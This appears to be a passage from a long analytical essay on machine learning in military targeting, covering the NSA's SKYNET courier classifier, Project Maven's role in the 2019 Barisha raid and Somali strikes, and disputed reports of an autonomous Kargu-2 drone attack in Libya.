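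The analysts started with about 55 million "selectors", or phone identities, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person may have several selectors by owning several SIM cards, and a family that shares a phone may have only one. For each selector, the analysts could measure 80 features of travel and phone use, such as how many different cell towers it had used and how many calls it received a day. The second presentation, which The Intercept (2015) describes, lists more specific behaviour they were looking for, including travel from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. It also lists frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only receive calls, visits to airports and overnight trips. These are all proxies, and many lorry drivers and salesmen would show several of them.

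The NSA had only seven examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. The analysts drew 100,000 selectors at random as examples of everyone else and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

They first averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked other phones by how close they came to that average. With the threshold set to find half the couriers, this method flagged 20% of the ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the whole population.

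They then tried a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of towers. Each tree is trained on a different random portion of the data, and a phone's score is the proportion of trees that classify it as a courier's.

To test the forest fairly, the analysts checked it on couriers it had not seen. They trained it on six of the seven couriers and the random phones, looked at how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this for each courier, a procedure called leave-one-out testing. At the threshold where it missed half the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

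Finally, they looked for more examples by searching Anchory, a database of intelligence reports, for the word "courier". They took the mobile numbers from the results and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After training on these as well, the forest flagged only 0.008% of the random phones but still missed half the couriers.

### What the percentages mean for 55 million phones

Both rates look tiny until someone multiplies them by the population.

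| Training examples | False positive rate | Per 100,000 random phones | Over 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

The share of flagged phones that would belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there were, which no outsider knows. If there were 1,000, a generous guess for people trusted to carry messages for a hunted leadership, the forest would flag 500 of them. At the higher false positive rate, precision would be about 0.5%, or one courier for every 200 phones on the list. At the lower rate, it would be about 10%. If there were only 100 couriers, 99% of the phones on the list would belong to other people even at the lower rate.

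The analysts looked at the top of the ranking, and the slides do not show that anyone drew up a list of 99,000. Among the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, where chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", which may have been true for narrowing down a search. But someone already under surveillance is not necessarily a courier. The Intercept reports that the visible part of this list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist".

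### Why seven couriers are too few

The two rates are uncertain. Half of seven couriers is not a whole number, so the threshold in effect depends on the score of the middle one. If that person had travelled a little less, the threshold would have been lower and the number of innocent phones above it could have been many times higher. Finding about half of seven couriers also gives little indication of what share the forest would find in general. If it found four, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 18% to 90%.

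The lower false positive rate is based on eight false positives among 100,000 phones. Another random sample might easily have contained four or fourteen, and with the usual margin of error, the estimate of 4,400 could be anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700. That range accounts only for chance in the sampling and assumes the rest of the test was sound.

The test is open to doubt for two reasons. The slides list seven pairs of numbers and SIM cards but do not establish that they belonged to seven different men. If one courier used two of the phones, then whenever the analysts held one back, the random forest had already been trained on the other. The test also covered only couriers whom the NSA had managed to identify. More careful couriers may have behaved quite differently, and the test could not show whether they did.

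The additional examples caused another problem. The analysts kept the phone numbers with interesting travel patterns, so the forest partly learned to recognise the trait they had used to choose its examples. After the new examples were added, one of the analysts' own measures worsened, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure averages the reciprocal of each hidden courier's rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1.

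Treating the owners of the randomly chosen phones as innocent was the smallest problem. If there were 1,000 couriers among 55 million phone users, a random sample of 100,000 would include about two.

The best-known critic of the experiment is Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's method "ridiculously optimistic" in a 2016 *Ars Technica* article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his main point, that there are "very few 'known terrorists'" with which to train and test a model. He added that the test would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. In calmer terms, he told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data are too few and unrepresentative and the validation is inadequate.

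The complaint that the analysts trained and tested the model on the same records does not hold for the couriers, since each one was held back from training in turn and used as a test. It may hold for the ordinary phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 used in training were also used in the test. If they were, the model had been trained to classify those phones as harmless, and the reported false positive rates are too low. Ball's point about the shortage of examples holds in either case.

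### Ahmad Zaidan

On one slide, the analysts showed the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief. The slide gives his watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received his recorded messages for broadcast. His job required him, like a courier, to travel to places where militants lived and to call people who knew them. None of the listed features recorded why a person travelled, so the random forest could correctly match Zaidan's phone use to a courier's without showing whether he was one. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by this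 standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect".

Zaidan was probably a suspect before the program scored him, since his watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him. He appears in the presentation as an example of what the program could do, but the presentation contains no evidence for the label. If the label was wrong, the analysts were counting a false positive as a success.

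In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria who had narrowly escaped five air strikes in the summer of 2016. Both believed they were on the "Kill List". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that this is the colloquial name for the people the government considers it lawful to kill or capture. In June 2018 the judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in *Zaidan v. Trump*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had listed Zaidan, but called the inference that he was therefore on the Kill List "mere speculation". Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked.

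Zaidan did not appeal. In January 2019 the government invoked the state secrets privilege in Kareem's case, and the same court dismissed it that September. The appeals court ordered the case dismissed on a different ground in *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021). It held that, with so many air forces over Syria, Kareem had not plausibly shown that any of the strikes was American and aimed at him. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case (Reprieve, *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*). No court decided whether either man was on such a list.

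### From a score to a strike

Some coverage of the slides drew much stronger conclusions than the judge was willing to draw. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, a summary of the *Ars Technica* article, links the flaws in the classifier to the deaths of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004. The slides do not make this link. They describe an experiment whose results the analysts called preliminary, and they do not mention any strike, threshold for action or procedure for passing names to the CIA.

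The purpose of the search also counts against a direct link. A courier is most useful alive because he may lead to the person who sent him, and the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes it as much more likely that analysts and commanders used programs like SKYNET as one of several sources when choosing targets.

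The same article still gives reasons for concern. Belonging to a suspect network, which is roughly what such a program estimates, does not make a person a lawful target, and people can come to treat a weak estimate as more reliable as it passes from one office to the next. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014, "we kill people based on metadata." His statement is good evidence that phone records were used in targeting, but he was not talking about SKYNET's scores. The documents prove that the NSA ran a poorly tested classifier on phone data from a large part of a country and that its analysts thought the results promising. Connecting a score with a death would require a different kind of evidence, such as the testimony that Israeli intelligence officers later gave about Lavender, a system for scoring people in Gaza.

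### The car in Kabul, 29 August 2021

People can infer a mistaken pattern without a classifier. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, American drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

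The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. He stopped at a building that analysts associated with the local branch of Islamic State, picked up colleagues, ran errands and loaded containers into the car. Those watching him thought the containers held explosives. *The New York Times* later used security camera footage and interviews to show that Ahmadi had been filling them with water to take home. When he pulled into the courtyard of his family's house, the commander approved the strike. A single missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

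The military at first said it had stopped an imminent attack, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". On 17 September the military admitted that all ten of the dead were civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The people watching the live video had missed a child who was visible at the house two minutes before the missile hit.

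The crews watched Ahmadi for eight hours, which should have given them many chances to discover their mistake. But each thing he did looked sinister only because they already suspected the car. Carrying containers to a Corolla, for example, is ordinary on almost any day in Kabul. The later observations therefore made the crews more confident without adding much evidence.

Said recommended that a separate team challenge the analysts' conclusions before future strikes. US officials told Lo Porto's family that such a team had already examined the intelligence before the attack in the Shawal Valley and had not found the hostages either.

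## Computer vision and the strike at Barisha, Syria, 2019

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video with AI, had no part in the strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that the ten Afghans killed "would have been alive" if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the work. The claim has some merit, because software that marks every person on a screen might have detected the child whom the people watching overlooked. It would also have correctly labelled the Corolla a vehicle, but that label would not have helped anyone see that the containers held water.

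In 2019, during an American raid on the Syrian village of Barisha, the computer vision software Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. People made the decision to fire, using the software as decision support.

### The purpose of Project Maven

By 2017, US drones were filming far more video than people could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, proposed using software to search the footage. According to Kraus, who reviewed the book, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In a demonstration, a white dot appeared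 whenever a certain object came into view. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017.

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to target people and objects with the help of AI, although Project Maven's public aim was to sort footage. Cukor also pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars, arguing that only use would improve the systems and teach troops to trust them.

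The first Maven models reached Somalia in December 2017. The special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later learned that the software could sometimes find people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, whose employees had protested against the work, let its contract end in 2019. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines detections with other intelligence. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

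### What a detection contains

A computer vision model of this kind learns from labelled examples. People draw a box around each object in thousands of video frames and name it. The model predicts the boxes and names, and a program measures how far the predictions are from the labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can process footage that nobody has labelled. For each object it finds, it produces a box, a category such as "person" or "vehicle", and a score. If the score is above the threshold, the box appears on the operator's screen.

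*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. A model trained this way learns how vehicles look from above in a particular landscape and light, and can do badly elsewhere. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and engineers had to retrain them overnight.

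Retraining can make the label "vehicle" more reliable, but the label still means only that part of an image resembles the vehicles in the training footage. It doesn't show who is inside, where they are going or whether they know that soldiers are on the road ahead. The NSA's analysts at least chose features that they thought couriers shared. Being a vehicle is hardly even a proxy for being a lawful target, because most vehicles on most roads, including in Syria, carry civilians. Evidence that a particular vehicle is a lawful target has to come from another source.

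### The night of the raid

Late on 26 October 2019, US special operations forces flew by helicopter to a compound in Barisha, in north-western Syria, to capture or kill the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, was on his way home in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He later said the three had been working as labourers at an olive press, while the cousins' relatives said the two men ran a van service. The shortest way to Barakat's village went through Barisha, and by his account none of the three knew that Baghdadi or any American troops were there.

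Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven then detected a vehicle that the military's observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in the attack.

The military's report of June 2020 gives a more exact timetable. National Public Radio (NPR), the American broadcaster, sued to obtain a redacted copy and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Early in the operation, US forces fired two volleys near the village to warn civilians to stay indoors. Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning. At 11.26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where they had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove another 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it.

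At 11.27 p.m., an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, about 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

The men got out, and one of them collapsed with shrapnel in his legs. Barakat was holding up his friend's head when a second attack killed both cousins and tore off Barakat's right hand. Surgeons later amputated part of his right arm. He can use only two fingers of his left hand and can no longer work.

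### The military's account

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, described the raid to reporters a few days later but did not mention the van until one of them asked about it. He then called it "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent". After NPR reported that the dead might be civilians, US Central Command opened an assessment, and in July 2020 it announced that its troops had acted properly. According to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that the van had accelerated towards a helicopter after the warning shots and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. Urban called them enemy combatants, though he acknowledged that they had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons.

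Several other claims supporting this account were contradicted or could not be confirmed. In 2019 a defence official said that, according to initial reports, someone in the van had fired on the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that nobody had fired from it. The pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested that the van was carrying weapons, but the assessment could not determine what had exploded. The investigators did not interview Barakat, and there is no indication that they visited the site. At the end of an enclosed summary, an analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were belligerents. Central Command said in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing one.

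The remaining evidence is the men's failure to stop after a warning shot, which suggests hostility only if an innocent driver would probably have stopped. With two or three seconds to react in the dark, a confused labourer could easily have done the same thing as a suicide bomber. Dana Pittard, a retired US major general who had helped lead the fight against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but also found the driver's reaction natural. A person who sees a shot in the dark without knowing where it came from may well accelerate.

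Running towards the compound is not much better evidence. Urban said the men would not have seemed threatening if they had run the other way. But Thomas Gregory, a political scientist who reviewed hundreds of reports on Iraqi civilians shot by US forces, told NPR that soldiers had also attacked people for running away, because they took them for escaping combatants.

The troops had reason to be afraid. They had been fighting moments earlier, and Islamic State often used car bombs. On the report's figures, the van was about 180 metres away when the warning shots came, and at 15 miles an hour it would have reached them in less than half a minute. This may explain why they fired, but it does not establish that the men were combatants. Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Defense Department, criticised the assessment for focusing on whether the troops had acted reasonably with the information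 they had, and not properly examining whether they had killed civilians by mistake. The rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian seems to favour Barakat, especially since the inquiry had about four months to look for evidence.

Central Command refused compensation, saying the men had shown hostile intent, and told NPR in 2023 that it had no plans to review the case again. The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that helps civilian victims of military strikes, had asked the Defense Department for a new review. The group had receipts showing that Barakat was transporting olives to a press in the days before the raid. After NPR inquired about the request, the department told the group it was looking into the case. Shabibi reports that the Pentagon opened a second review but has never released the results.

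### What Maven contributed

Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, also states that the military used Maven in the operation against Baghdadi, but that review and Shabibi both rely on Manson's reporting. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, but no official document on Maven's role is public. Kraus suggests that the people who ran the project may sometimes have given Manson a curated view of it. They had a reason to claim some credit for a celebrated raid, so they are more likely to have exaggerated what the software did than to have hidden it.

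It is also uncertain whether the vehicle Maven detected was Barakat's van. Shabibi writes that Maven detected "a vehicle" as the van drove through Barisha, and treats the two as the same, which is the natural reading. But McKenzie's phrase "one of the vehicles" implies that there were others, and NPR's articles on the military's assessment, written before Maven's role was known, do not mention the software. A drone's log would probably show whether the vehicle was the van.

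If the alert was for the van, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The error came when people had to decide what the vehicle was doing there. The alert gave a commander one more thing to judge in the middle of a raid, with perhaps a minute to do it and no information that would help distinguish a farm labourer from a fighter. Nobody can say whether, without the alert, the troops would have let the van pass or noticed it later, when it was closer and seemed more dangerous.

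The case therefore differs from the loss of the Tornado in 2003, when the Patriot's computer misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile. At Barisha the helicopter crew and the commander on the ground acted on a correct label, and more accurate software would not have saved the three men.

### How accurate the models were

Accuracy matters more in the many cases where the label on the screen is wrong. Published figures for Maven come from different years and measure different things. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong in the early deployment in Somalia, which is a measure of precision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, Manson puts the first models' "detection accuracy" below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. This could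 mean that most of the boxes were wrong or that the models missed most of the objects. Wrong boxes would waste an operator's attention or put a false target in front of a commander, while missed objects would leave people relying on a picture with most of the vehicles missing.

In the best-known comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The corps had been testing the Maven Smart System for targeting since 2020. These percentages are for tanks, which have a distinctive shape and are nearly always military. They give little idea of how well the 2019 models recognised a van at night, and they do not include how often Maven reported a tank where there was none.

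The software's clear advantage over people is speed. *Point, click, destroy* recounts a video test in which a man took 40 seconds to notice a person whom Maven detected in under one. More recent figures also tend to measure output. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. One officer described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." As the number of targets rises, each gets less human attention unless the number of reviewers also grows.

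### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

If Maven made strikes more precise, as its supporters argue, civilian deaths might be expected to fall where the military introduced it. Shabibi tested this with Airwars' records from Somalia, comparing the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the other numbers.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
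|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If the number killed per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Maven may still have contributed, because one of its goals was to find more targets faster, which could have led to more strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this is weak evidence. The earlier period had so few strikes that a gap of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in four or five.

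In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, said the old standard had required more evidence before a strike, including informants, video and intercepted communications, according to The War Horse. Oladipo (2026) writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the new rules also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes.

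Strikes increased at once. An AFP report carried by SpaceWar dates the surge to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. Shabibi's earlier period covers about 16 months under the strict rules and eight under the loose ones, while the later period falls entirely under the loose ones. Any before-and-after comparison that starts in December 2015 therefore includes the effect of the rules along with any effect of the software.

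Around the same time, the United States also began striking Islamic State's Somali branch and made more use of private military contractors. The first such strike was on 3 November 2017, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). A person with experience of the strikes told The Continent, in *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, that there had been "almost no quality control" on vetting the contractors and that crews in Africa had to pass fewer checks than crews in Afghanistan. Careless vetting could have led to more civilian deaths even without computer vision.

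It is unclear how much of the later period Maven affected, because the troops in Somalia had disconnected it at first. The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars once counted at least 71 civilians killed by US action in Somalia since 2007. At the time of that count, US Africa Command had admitted only two deaths. The new comparison gives at least 104 in four years, so the totals evidently depend on how researchers collect and grade the reports.

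Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is correct, but the comparison would probably not reveal a modest reduction. If Maven had prevented a few deaths while the looser rules caused many more, the total would still have risen. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events but could lead readers to infer a cause that the data cannot establish.

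A better test would start in April 2017, when the loose rules already applied, though this would leave only eight months of data from before Maven was in use. It would also compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, which outsiders cannot do because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. According to Airwars, the Pentagon first did so publicly for individual strikes in February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq. The military later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

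## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries both recognition software and a warhead. Unlike Maven, which marked objects on a screen and left the attack to people, it could in principle attack whatever it recognised without an operator's approval. In 2021, UN investigators wrote that such drones had taken part in attacks on retreating soldiers in Libya, and news reports soon described the first killing by an autonomous weapon. It is not known whether that happened. The Kargu-2 acted as an autonomous weapon only if its software picked the targets, rather than an operator watching a video screen, as in an ordinary remote-controlled attack.

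### How the drone finds a target

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition with four rotors, made by the state-owned company STM. One soldier can carry and operate it. When STM first showed it in 2017, it could fly for ten minutes and reach targets 5 km away, according to Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017). The current model, described on STM's *KARGU* page, flies for half an hour, has a range of up to 10 km and weighs 7.7 kg with its payload. It has a daylight and an infrared camera, and the operator controls it from a touchscreen.

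Under manual control, the drone may still fly itself to the area, but the operator studies the video and chooses what to attack. Software can then track that object in the video and guide the dive. The operator can call off the attack and bring the drone back.

To choose a target without an operator, the drone must rely on an onboard classifier, and it dives at something that fits its target profile. This needs no radio link, which is attractive in a war where both sides jam each other's signals.

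"Autonomous" can refer to the flying, the tracking or the choice of target, and STM's advertising did not clearly separate them. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) lists an "autonomous and precise hit" and onboard detection and classification of objects among the drone's features. The product text in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), published months before the controversy, mentions "autonomous and manual modes". Either description could fit a drone that picks out a lorry itself, or one that loses its link after the operator has marked the lorry and then completes the dive.

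### What the UN Panel wrote

In April 2019, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government air defences, artillery and drones, in breach of a UN arms embargo. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital.

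The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of the embargo, described this campaign in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), UN document S/2021/229. Two sentences in paragraph 63 of the 548-page report became famous. In the first, the panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. In the second, it wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

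The "or" in the first sentence leaves open which weapon carried out any particular attack. The government's forces also had the Bayraktar TB2, a much larger armed drone that people fly by remote control. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one when it attacks. The passage gives no place, date or number for the attacks and does not mention anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Many news reports put the attack in March 2020, but that is when the offensive began. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date the Panel identified the Kargu-2.

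The Panel's sources are also unclear. *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, an Aviation Week article by Trimble, said that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. Paragraph 63 does have such a footnote, but it follows a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones. For the Kargu-2, the Panel refers only to an annex with an infographic about the weapon. A general note to the whole section lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, published analyses, social media commentary and the Panel's own work. The claim may therefore have had one source or several, and readers cannot tell which, if any, knew how the drones had selected their targets.

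The Panel's statement that it relied on corroborated evidence deserves some weight, but the pandemic restricted the Panel's travel, and Turkey did not answer its questions in detail. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative*, a French analysis, points out that investigators without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could hardly have established that the drones were flying without an operator. The Panel also had little need to find out, because its task was to identify illegal arms transfers, and sending a Kargu-2 to Libya broke the embargo whether or not an operator controlled it.

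### How the story grew

The passage attracted almost no attention until late May 2021, when the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The headline, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121*, was "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". He wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case.

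Other accounts were less careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" only in the next paragraph. A CNET story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the Panel's first sentence but left out the words about other armed drones without marking the cut, so the autonomous weapons appeared to have done all the hunting. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots, made a similar cut, though with an ellipsis, and treated autonomous use as established. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the phrase "autonomous mode" to the Panel, though it does not appear in the passage. A Business Insider headline described a "rogue" drone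 attacking a person without instructions, although an autonomous weapon attacks because someone has launched it to do so.

The idea that people had died came partly from a misreading of paragraph 64, where the Panel writes, "These suffered significant casualties". "These" refers to the Pantsir S-1, a lorry-mounted air defence system named in the sentence before. Kallenborn took the phrase as a sign that the drones had probably killed people, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The Verge applied it to Haftar's forces in general. Men may well have died when drones destroyed the Pantsirs, but the Panel mentions no deaths, and it attributes the losses to the larger drones and the autonomous weapons together.

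Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), an NPR story, noted that the Panel had not explicitly said that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. It also quoted Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who did not see why the news had attracted so much attention, since armies had used loitering munitions for some time.

Franke had a point, because the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for hours and dive onto an air defence radar when it detects the signal, with no further human decision. The Panel also lists a Harpy among the weapons supplied to the Libyan government's side. In answer, Kallenborn told The Verge that a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar but might look like a soldier to a camera. That is a good reason to worry more about the Kargu-2 than about the Harpy, but it does not help establish what happened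 in Libya.

### Denials and later evidence

STM denied that the drone attacks by itself. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until impact, the EurAsian Times reported. By this account, the software only navigates and distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, acknowledged in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field an autonomous version but said that it attacked only targets it had identified with complete certainty. Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel attributed the campaign to Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, so his assurance does not necessarily cover a Libyan operator.

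Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, but STM had an equally obvious interest in making its earlier boasts. STM's current page says that the operator carries out the entire strike. The company may have changed the wording because of the scandal, or because the old wording had exaggerated what the drone could do. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that a defence contractor's claims about AI are often about as credible as a denial from someone misusing an autonomous weapon.

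Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. But in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn maintained that the weapon could attack people autonomously but acknowledged that nobody knew whether an operator had used it that way. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that the drone had this capability but saw no proof that anyone had used it. McDonald added that the fighting had also involved howitzers and long-range rockets, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

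UNIDIR's commentary concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the attack amounted to autonomous warfare. According to the commentary, the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps distinguish people from cars, but probably not do much more. This is the most convincing of the assessments because it relies on neither STM's advertising nor its denials. An autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one. Flight logs, intercepted signals or an operator's testimony would be much better evidence than sightings or wreckage, but none has become public.

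Nothing published since has settled the matter. According to STM (2026), one operator at a military exercise in Turkey in May 2026 launched 20 Kargus, which flew to the area and attacked together. STM's chief called this fully autonomous destruction of targets, but the company also writes that the targets were "designated", which suggests that people had chosen them. The exercise is also poor evidence of what the drone could do six years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that a reported Ukrainian test from around mid-2024 would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, so the journal's editors evidently do not count Libya.

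### Could a camera recognise surrender?

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that whether such a drone can obey the law is a more important question than who its first victim was. The retreat from Tripoli is a difficult test. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets, but Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Customary law provides the same basic protection in civil wars. In a rout, some soldiers will be withdrawing to fight again, some surrendering and some wounded, and software that looks for a "person" will correctly label them all without distinguishing lawful targets from those who are protected.

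To spare people who are surrendering or wounded, the drone would need a further classifier trained on examples of surrender and injury. Such footage is scarce, especially from above, and the signs vary. People who surrender may raise their hands, kneel, wave a shirt or simply stop. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, warned in 2013 that it would be difficult for robots to detect whether a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Rešlová includes the warning in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC's casebook, and asks students whether the Kargu-2 had to be able to make these distinctions.

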